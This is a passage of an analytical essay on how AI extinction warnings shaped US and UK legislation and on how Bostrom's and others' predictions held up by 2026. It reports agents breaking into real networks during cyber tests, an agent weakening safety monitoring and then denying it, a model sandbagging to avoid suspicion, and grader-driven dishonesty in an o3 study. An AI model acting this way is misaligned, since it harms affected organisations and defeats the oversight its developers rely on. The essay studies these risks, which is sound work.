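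Still, the break-ins don't explain why Sanders sought a ban when most of his colleagues didn't. He had been thinking about extinction for months, with help from campaigners. Tegmark, who co-founded the institute behind the 2023 letter and the October statement, sat on the April panel where Sanders spoke of "a runaway train with no brakes" (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, had decided that the field had plenty of findings but too few people to explain them, and he appeared with Sanders in a viral video on superhuman AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the video as part of a wider drive to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilisation.

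The best explanation combines the campaign and the break-ins. Sanders had got the idea of a prohibition from the campaign by March at the latest, when he was asking only for a moratorium on data centres. The break-ins gave him a reason to propose a prohibition himself. The book is part of the campaign and may have persuaded people who then persuaded him, but nothing he or Casar has published about the bill mentions it. They might well have done the same if Yudkowsky and Soares had never written it.

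The influence of their older ideas is harder to rule out. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* recounts how people who worry about AI had long played what the journalist Alys Key called "an inside game" of research and quiet persuasion. This had put some of them in the laboratories. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, publicly backed him up, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In Peter Haas's terms, Hubinger was a carrier of ideas, and Hubinger got more attention in Congress in three days than the book had in a year.

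### Congress after Coxon

In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members, most of them Democrats, who called for urgent action that week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow data-centre bill and showed no sign of wanting to do more.

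An employee's warning carries weight because he gives something up to deliver it, as Coxon did when he left after four months and forfeited his shares. Coxon's warning also came weeks after the break-ins, so people could connect it with something that had happened. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared researchers' estimates to a hypothetical warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Tristan Harris had used almost the same comparison in 2023, when his only evidence was a survey.

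A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI.

The book also brought together people who agree on little else. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon, Sanders and Bannon were all due to appear at a "pro-human" event in Washington on 15 September. Sanders and Bannon both see AI as something a few rich men are doing to everyone else, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would kill everyone even if its owners had good intentions.

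### The British campaign

ControlAI, a campaign group with an office in London, had been making a similar case to MPs and peers in individual briefings since before the book came out. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had endorsed its statement. The signatories said that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Labour had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto but had not yet introduced a law.

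The first sentence of the ControlAI statement that British legislators signed refers to the Nobel laureates and chief executives who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Rishi Sunak had quoted that May 2023 declaration, and the legislators were still relying on it two and a half years later. They could not have taken the ControlAI statement from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because ControlAI was collecting signatures months before anyone could read the book.

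By September 2026, British supporters of a ban had a bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to fears that powerful systems were escaping human control. The article came out on the day Coxon resigned, so Coxon can't have prompted the British bill either. The agents' break-ins that summer and ControlAI's patient lobbying are more plausible influences than the book, though the evidence for each is mainly timing.

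### The June order and the smaller bills

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare for the security risks of the most capable AI models, use AI to defend computer networks, and create a process for reviewing new models before release. Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes the framework as voluntary and says it gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before the public.

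The break-ins can't explain the order, which came a month before the companies disclosed them. A simpler explanation is that by 2026 the newest models had become very good at hacking, which gave any agency with a network to protect a reason to care. *AI 2027* may also have had some influence, since Vance had read it and the theft of a model is a turning point in its plot. Aschenbrenner had also warned that laboratories guarded their secrets badly, but nobody involved has mentioned either text. Trump had not adopted the book's view of superintelligence. At the United Nations in September he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

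Most of the bills in Congress are much milder than the one from Sanders and Casar:

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules for audits, risk management and reports of dangerous incidents.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models.
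- Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents and dangerous capabilities.

The article on Lieu's website uses the break-ins, which it calls "warning shots", to argue for these bills. A kill switch might well have helped with the agents of 2026, but it would be little use against the machine in the book, which would expect its makers to use the switch and would act first.

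By December there were stronger proposals. The newsletter Transformer reported that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The second idea resembles what the 1,100 employees had requested in August, but the resemblance and the timing are the only evidence of a connection. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, so an AI safety law is now more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

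Specialists are arguing over clauses that no bestseller discusses. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), an essay by someone working in AI safety, describes draft rules for the outside evaluators that the government might license. One version would admit only for-profit companies, which would exclude METR, a non-profit that has spent years testing whether models can escape human control.

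## What influence did sceptical and optimistic writers have?

Critics of the writers who wanted to ban superintelligence also wrote popular books and testified to Congress. Some thought AI was too weak to be so dangerous, some thought it would spread slowly, and others thought the real danger was delay. They had no more success with legislation than the writers they opposed. Their clearest link to a vote was a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, which passed the House in May 2025 and lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1. The optimists did better at getting people who agreed with them into the White House.

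### What they claimed

Melanie Mitchell, who corrected Senator Murphy's post about ChatGPT in 2023, had published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* in 2019. She argued that programs with impressive test scores often lacked common sense and failed on slightly unusual examples, and she thought human-level AI was a long way off. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are harsher in *The AI Con* (2025). They describe chatbots as machines that produce text without understanding it, and "AI" as a term companies use to sell them.

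*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is more selective. VentureBeat traces it to slides Narayanan shared in 2019, in which he said that much of what companies were selling as AI "does not and cannot work". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is improving quickly. They mainly criticise predictive AI, meaning programs that estimate what will happen to a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

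In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor turned from AI's limits to how quickly it would spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide whether to use them, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory doesn't cause a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions", which they expect to do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to prepare society to withstand damage and recover from it, an approach they call resilience.

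The investor Marc Andreessen argued for faster AI development in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 16 October 2023. He claimed that AI will save lives, so anyone who slows it down lets people die, which he called "a form of murder" in a passage quoted by 404 Media. He counted the deaths caused by waiting but not any caused by releasing something unsafe. By the same reasoning, every clinical trial that delayed the release of an effective drug would be wrong.

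### Narayanan and Andreessen at the Senate forums

Chuck Schumer invited both Andreessen and Narayanan to his private forums in 2023. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported the day after the manifesto appeared that Andreessen already had Schumer's attention and was due at the forum on 24 October. His invitation was therefore probably not a result of the manifesto. He also ran Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest investment firms.

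In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, Narayanan (2023) gave senators the main argument of *AI Snake Oil* on 1 November, almost a year before the book came out. He argued that whether someone repays a loan depends partly on things nobody can know in advance, so better programs can't remove all prediction errors. His best example was a tool that hundreds of hospitals had bought to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Independent researchers measured how often the tool ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't. It did so 63 percent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 percent claimed by the seller and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

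He asked for public lists of automated decision systems, tests of whether they work, a right to challenge their decisions, and stricter government purchasing. He thought existing regulators could do all this without a new agency. Schumer's roadmap of May 2024 didn't propose an agency either, but IBM's witness had made a similar argument a year earlier, and Congress seldom creates agencies. The statement is good evidence that the sceptics' case reached senators, but only the resemblance and the timing suggest that it affected what they wrote.

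### The argument from past panics

People often dismiss warnings about AI by pointing out that earlier technologies caused similar fears. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at ITIF, the think tank that later opposed Sanders's ban, gave senators an unusually careful version of this argument in December 2023. Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, reasoned as follows:

1. Most predictions of catastrophe are about what Ian Hogarth called "God-like AI" in his *Financial Times* essay.
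2. People have often accused scientists of playing God. The accusation tells a story about arrogance but provides no facts.
3. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, caused a similar fear. Physicists used it to find a particle that a popular book of 1993 had named the "God particle", and some people worried that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.
4. It didn't, and it would have been a mistake to stop the research.
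5. Officials still shouldn't ignore the risks of AI. Experts disagree about AGI, and officials can't know which of them are right.

She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to alert if someone built it.

Omaar is right that a frightening name is not evidence, and her example shows how a popular book can attach such a name to a subject for decades. Her fifth step also avoids the usual mistake of assuming that this alarm must be false because the last one was.

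The comparison with the collider is weak. Physicists dismissed the fear of a black hole because cosmic rays with more energy than the collider could produce had been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, not because earlier panics had been false. Nobody has a comparable record for machines smarter than people. Many of the people building AI are also afraid of it, whereas the collider's builders thought the collider was safe.

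Conclusions drawn from past panics also depend on which examples are chosen. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. They were right, and governments phased the gases out. No list of past panics could include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write it.

Her institute would depend on companies volunteering and whistleblowers coming forward. Unlike a signal from a distant star, an AGI already running in a company's data centre might not leave the institute enough time to respond after detecting it.

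Her statement shows that Hogarth's essay had reached the US Senate within eight months, though a critic brought it there. The 2024 roadmap asked Senate committees to define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks, which is close to the first task she gave her institute, but any of the other witnesses could have suggested this.

### Optimists in the White House

President Trump gave several posts to people with views like Andreessen's. He made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a senior policy adviser. Goldman (2025) reported that Sacks and Krishnan produced the AI plan of July 2025, which made more than 90 recommendations for speeding up AI and keeping America ahead. Dean Ball, who wrote a newsletter critical of state AI laws, drafted much of the plan as an official in the White House science office.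 All three were carriers of ideas in Peter Haas's sense.

They also talked about pessimism much as Andreessen had. In June 2025 Sacks told technology executives that "we're losing this perception battle" to "AI doomerism", according to CIO Dive. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned the following January that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios was Trump's science adviser, so his remarks are first-hand evidence of what the administration wanted.

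None of them credited the manifesto in these remarks, and Andreessen's influence has other explanations. He gave millions of dollars to groups supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. AI companies had also changed their position independently of him. Sam Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, told them in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

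The optimists then lost some of their influence on policy. By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Trump issued his order on reviewing new models the same month.

### The campaign to block state laws

Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), had argued for years that governments should let people try new technologies without asking permission first. In 2024, he used the website of the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where he works, to propose a moratorium on AI regulation, according to the institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. He submitted the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025 in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

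The committee published a draft law containing a moratorium 38 days later. Thierer testified at its invitation on 21 May, warning that innovators were being squeezed between European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state rules. The House passed the bill the next day. This is the best documentary evidence of influence by any of the sceptics or optimists. It doesn't prove that Thierer caused the vote, because technology companies were lobbying against state rules and some committee members already wanted a single national standard.

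Thierer had called his proposal a "learning period". The House clause, quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or "automated decision systems". It didn't require Congress to study AI or write national rules during that time.

The clause would also have blocked many measures that other sceptics wanted. Narayanan had asked senators for more scrutiny of automated decision systems, and Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by such systems. *AI as Normal Technology* came out after Thierer's submission, so it didn't inspire the moratorium, and it offers weak support for one. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws about present harms such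 as deepfakes.

Senators tried a five-year compromise, then removed the clause on 1 July, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes. Trump signed his order to discourage state laws that December. In March 2026 his administration sent Congress a four-page framework that still didn't settle whether to override state laws, according to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026).

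There is little sign so far of the squeeze on American AI companies that Thierer feared. The states kept their power to regulate, while American companies invested more in AI than ever and stayed ahead of China. But Colorado postponed its law in 2025, so strict state rules haven't been fully tested.

### Predictions and second thoughts

The claim that AI systems are weak has held up worst. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Claude later cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A proof that passes such a check can't merely sound right. Bender and Hanna can still say that the machine understands nothing, but anyone who concluded from this that it could never do original work was wrong.

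Mitchell's observation that AI can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one has held up better. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail three-quarters of one kind of complex coding task. The case against predictive AI has also held up, because a better language model still can't predict who will lose a job next year.

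Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has narrowly held so far. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a tournament in which people took the top two places and an AI came third. On persuasion, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 beat human opponents in most online debates when it had a few facts about the person it was trying to persuade. But its opponents had no special training, and nobody was asked to act against their own interests.

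Their forecast of slow economic change has held up best. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted it but rejected their views on safety. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since hired 55 percent more of them, though it uses more than 250 AI models. Narayanan similarly argues that many companies still need engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code.

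Narayanan and Kapoor answered Thompson in May 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They said slow adoption protects jobs but not computer networks, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. They opposed restricting models, arguing that rivals catch up within months and that AI has no scarce ingredient, like enriched uranium, for inspectors to control. They said governments should therefore use the time to protect hospitals and power grids and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, though they conceded that limiting access might help in the short run. Their proposals would do more against criminals using AI than against an AI system that its makers couldn't control.

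Narayanan and Kapoor have also added a condition to their main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. This condition makes the theory harder to refute, but it also identifies what they and their critics disagree about. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, predicts that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits irrelevant.

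Evidence from autumn 2026 favoured Narayanan and Kapoor, though later evidence may not. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the published method's improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced.

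In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI improving itself with no people involved could break human control. He called this a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. His position is now closer to that of the people who wrote the warnings, several of whom have also wanted governments to set limits on this kind of self-improvement.

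## How well have the warnings about losing control of AI held up?

Officials in Washington, London and Beijing have all repeated parts of the same warning, that an AI system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend and that they could be unable to stop it. The books that did most to spread it were Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* and, much later, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom was wrong about how engineers would build advanced AI, but he and the others were largely right about how it would misbehave. Nobody knows yet whether a system would hide a hostile plan for long, or whether progress will become explosive once AI does most AI research.

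### A program that rewrites itself

Bostrom described a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own design. At first it would rely on trial and error and its programmers' help, but later it would understand its own workings well enough to write better versions of itself. The programmers would have to give it a final goal, and much of his book is about how hard it is to specify one safely.

Companies have built AI differently. Once a network has learned to predict text, they use reinforcement learning, in which they set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust its numbers to favour whatever scored best. Nobody writes down a final goal at any point. A finished model doesn't normally change its own numbers while people are using it. To get a better model, the company trains a new one, which takes months and many chips.

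The evidence so far contradicts the prediction of a self-rewriting program, but it supports the prediction that AI would pursue goals. In 2022 ChatGPT answered one message at a time, and people could reasonably doubt that it was pursuing anything. By 2026 companies were selling agents that work on a task for hours and try another approach when one fails. Unlike Bostrom's machine, which would have kept a single goal forever, these agents get a new task from the user each time.

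His mistake about design matters for policy because it made AI look harder to regulate than it has been so far. A program that improved itself on ordinary computers could appear anywhere, but large training runs need data centres full of chips, which officials can find and count. Both Biden's order and MIRI's draft treaty relied on this. Yudkowsky had also once expected a self-rewriting program, but he corrected the mistake in his 2025 book with Soares.

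### Instructions taken literally

In Bostrom's best-known examples, a machine carries out an order in a way nobody wanted. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Russell compared the problem to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Kissinger described a simpler version, in which AI misreads its instructions because it lacks context.

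Kissinger's version of the warning has held up poorly. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are usually good at working out what people mean, even when people don't say it outright. Leading chatbots can explain why someone who asks an AI to make people smile doesn't want it to paralyze their faces.

Bostrom wrote that the machine might know exactly what its programmers had meant and still do something else, because its goal was what they had specified and not what they had intended. Software engineers now often see small examples of this. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the non-profit METR that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, reports more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. It also lists 24 incidents from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and METR believes most of those happened while people were using the models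 for real work.

The break-ins of 2026 were more serious. They began with a common kind of security test in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In four cases, Claude models got into real organisations' systems instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. Claude's instructions falsely stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so a human tester given the same instructions might have done some of the same things. OpenAI reported a similar mistake by Irregular, a company that tests its models.

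A test by Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to explain away. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on the company's own weak security, but also on "motivated reasoning" by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Bostrom's paperclip machine also does harm in pursuit of a narrow task, though on a far larger scale.

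It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad as its four cases, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign that a model might have reached the internet. In the British test, where every run had internet access, about one in five went wrong. Both companies' models were running without the safeguards against hacking that the public versions have, so neither figure applies directly to the products people use.

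The most serious case at OpenAI came in July 2026, when its agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) covered the technical reports that followed in August and noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. OpenAI later said it had seen earlier signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

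The evidence therefore contradicts the popular version of this warning and supports Bostrom's.

### Unwanted goals

An agent that goes too far in completing its task is still trying to do what someone asked, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also predicted that training would produce systems with goals of their own. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception.

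During reinforcement learning an automated grader scores the model's attempts. A model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave just like one that aims only for a high score, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell them apart:

1. They took two copies of OpenAI's o3 model from the same stage of its training.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed these preferences.
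3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor and could finish only by breaking its promise.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke it.

Early in training, the copy of the model that believed the grader would reward a finished task broke its promise 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other copy. Late in training, the rates were 87 percent and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the model's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, and the model notices that the grader rewards even ones and ignores the user.

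The same thing happened with choices that have no moral content, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model were more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Training another OpenAI model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The grader's supposed preferences shifted that model's behaviour by 86 points on average, up from 33 before the training.

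These results support the prediction that training can produce unwanted goals, but the experiment has limits. The versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, and the public never used them. The researchers also chose the most striking transcripts as examples. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine that needs the world's energy and materials for its own purposes. Nobody has found one, and getting a high score is a much more modest goal.

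### Concealment

Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system to hide its goals until its makers can no longer respond. There is now good evidence of concealment in short episodes. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model got hold of a test's answers and handed in a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

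None of these cases shows a plan that lasted beyond the task. The o3 experiment doesn't distinguish between a model that values a high score for its own sake and one that seeks high scores so that its developers will leave its other goals alone. Only the second would be likely to make a treacherous turn.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most detailed argument that people aren't losing control of AI. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe, general misalignment that it didn't know about. But it acknowledged that models might recognise its tests more often than it believed, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

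METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only the internal version of the report, not the underlying data, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it cut nothing. Bostrom expected weak systems to be safe, so he would have accepted their main reason, but that reason gets weaker with each new model.

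The evidence on long-term concealment is therefore inconclusive, and the question may become harder to investigate. Developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of its Astra model, this reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than before. Even in the o3 study, the models chose what the grader wanted in about 40 percent of transcripts but wrote about the grader in only about 30 percent.

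Outsiders also depend on what companies decide to publish. By mid-October OpenAI had released 19 accounts of misbehaving agents, but it had not initially included a case in which its agents ran their own message board on a German wiki. After a report exposed that case, the company said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand". Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that American transparency laws would not have covered these events. The published cases show that agents do such things, but not how often.

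### Explosive progress

Bostrom thought that once AI did most of the work of improving AI, going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between days and a few years. AI companies' accounts of how close this is don't quite agree.

In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. AI wrote most of Google's production code, according to the technology news site Decrypt, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of its models' abilities had been rising steadily, without a sudden jump.

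Then on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true. AI may do a large share of the work while progress continues at its old rate, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The statements also served different purposes, since a company benefits from finding nothing alarming when it writes a safety report, while its chief benefits from sounding ahead of his rivals in an interview about new products.

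AI can increase the amount of code much more than it speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can help only up to a limit. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, a project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of its original time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. In Bostrom's terms, AI has increased optimisation power by less than it has increased the amount of code. This is Kwa's own view, and some of his colleagues disagree. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do the other work well.

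The evidence from Anthropic is more worrying but harder to interpret. The company has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. The evaluators saw a lot of private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed overall.

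Experts disagree about where automated AI research is heading even when they look at the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see the start of a rapid acceleration and others who see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The companies take the first possibility seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

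The warning that AI progress could become explosive has not yet been tested, because it depends on AI taking over AI research. People still direct that research, and AI agents fell far short of human researchers in Owen and Bye's test. A takeoff within days looks unlikely while each new model takes months to train, though AI could improve the software around an existing model much faster. A takeoff over a few years is still quite possible.

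### Human-level AI by 2040

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller asked several groups of AI researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 170 replied. Their median estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2022, an even chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

Bostrom reported these dates in *Superintelligence* but thought the researchers had given too little weight to later dates. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggested that human-level AI was about eighty years away and noted that this was more cautious than the typical AI researcher's guess. Both men expected it later than many of their colleagues did, though policymakers often heard that they were alarmists about timing.

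Researchers' estimates have since changed considerably. AI Impacts' surveys used a higher bar, machines that are better than people at every task, and their median estimates were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Individuals can change their minds much faster. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, he tried some new agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer."

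The 2040 forecast can't be judged for another fourteen years, but the date looks more likely to prove too late than too early. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that no human expert had been able to solve, and they write most of the code at leading laboratories. They still can't do most jobs on their own, especially physical jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

### The White House of 2016 and other governments

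President Obama's science advisers could have read Bostrom's book when they set superintelligence aside in 2016. The table compares their report with the books.

| Question | The books | The White House in 2016 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When would human-level AI arrive? | Around 2040, according to Bostrom's survey | Not for at least decades | Both look too slow |
| Would AI pursue unwanted goals? | Yes, unless people solved the control problem | No special attention to the question | Supports the books |
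| Would it conceal them? | Yes, once it was clever enough | Did not consider it | Supports the books for short episodes only |
| What should come first? | Research on control | Existing problems of security, privacy and safety | Supports both |

The advisers' timetable was no worse than Bostrom's, since "at least decades" from 2016 is compatible with 2040. They also hedged by asking a government committee to watch for AI milestones and report on them. Their security advice was better than it looked at the time, since a properly isolated test environment would have prevented most of the known break-ins.

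The advisers predicted what would go wrong less accurately than the books did, because they expected AI to fail in the same ways as any other autonomous system. A faulty autopilot doesn't rationalise breaking the rules or deny it afterwards. Expecting familiar failures was their most consequential mistake, because ordinary safety testing assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the test, whereas o3's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader wanted.

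Governments' later warnings have held up better when they described a behaviour than when they estimated a probability. Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned deception, and within three years companies were publishing cases of deception by their own agents. China's 2024 framework warned of AI that tries to seize control. Agents have since accessed computers without authorisation, but none is known to have tried to seize control. Britain's government science office called an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely" in 2023, while Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten. No event since then could have shown whether either estimate was right.

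### Predictions that are hard to refute

A sceptic can object that no model's behaviour could count against the books' warnings. Misbehaviour confirms them, and a model that behaves well may just be waiting for a chance to misbehave. A theory that fits every observation predicts nothing, so officials should be slow to restrict an industry because of it.

Bostrom would reply that he offered the treacherous turn as a reason to distrust tests, not as a way to recognise a dangerous system. He also acknowledged in his preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". Yudkowsky and Soares reply with their comparison to a chess program. They say they don't know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would win, but they are sure humanity would lose.

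The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because people are confident in the program after watching it win thousands of games, and nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything. But the objection does not apply to everything in the books. The prediction of a self-rewriting program was specific enough to be wrong. The o3 experiment could also have counted against Yudkowsky and Soares, if more training had shifted the model from satisfying its grader toward doing what its developers wanted. No experiment of that kind can test their claim that everyone would die, because the only decisive test is to build a superintelligence, which they want governments to prevent.

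## Did warnings of extinction push other harms and other voices aside?

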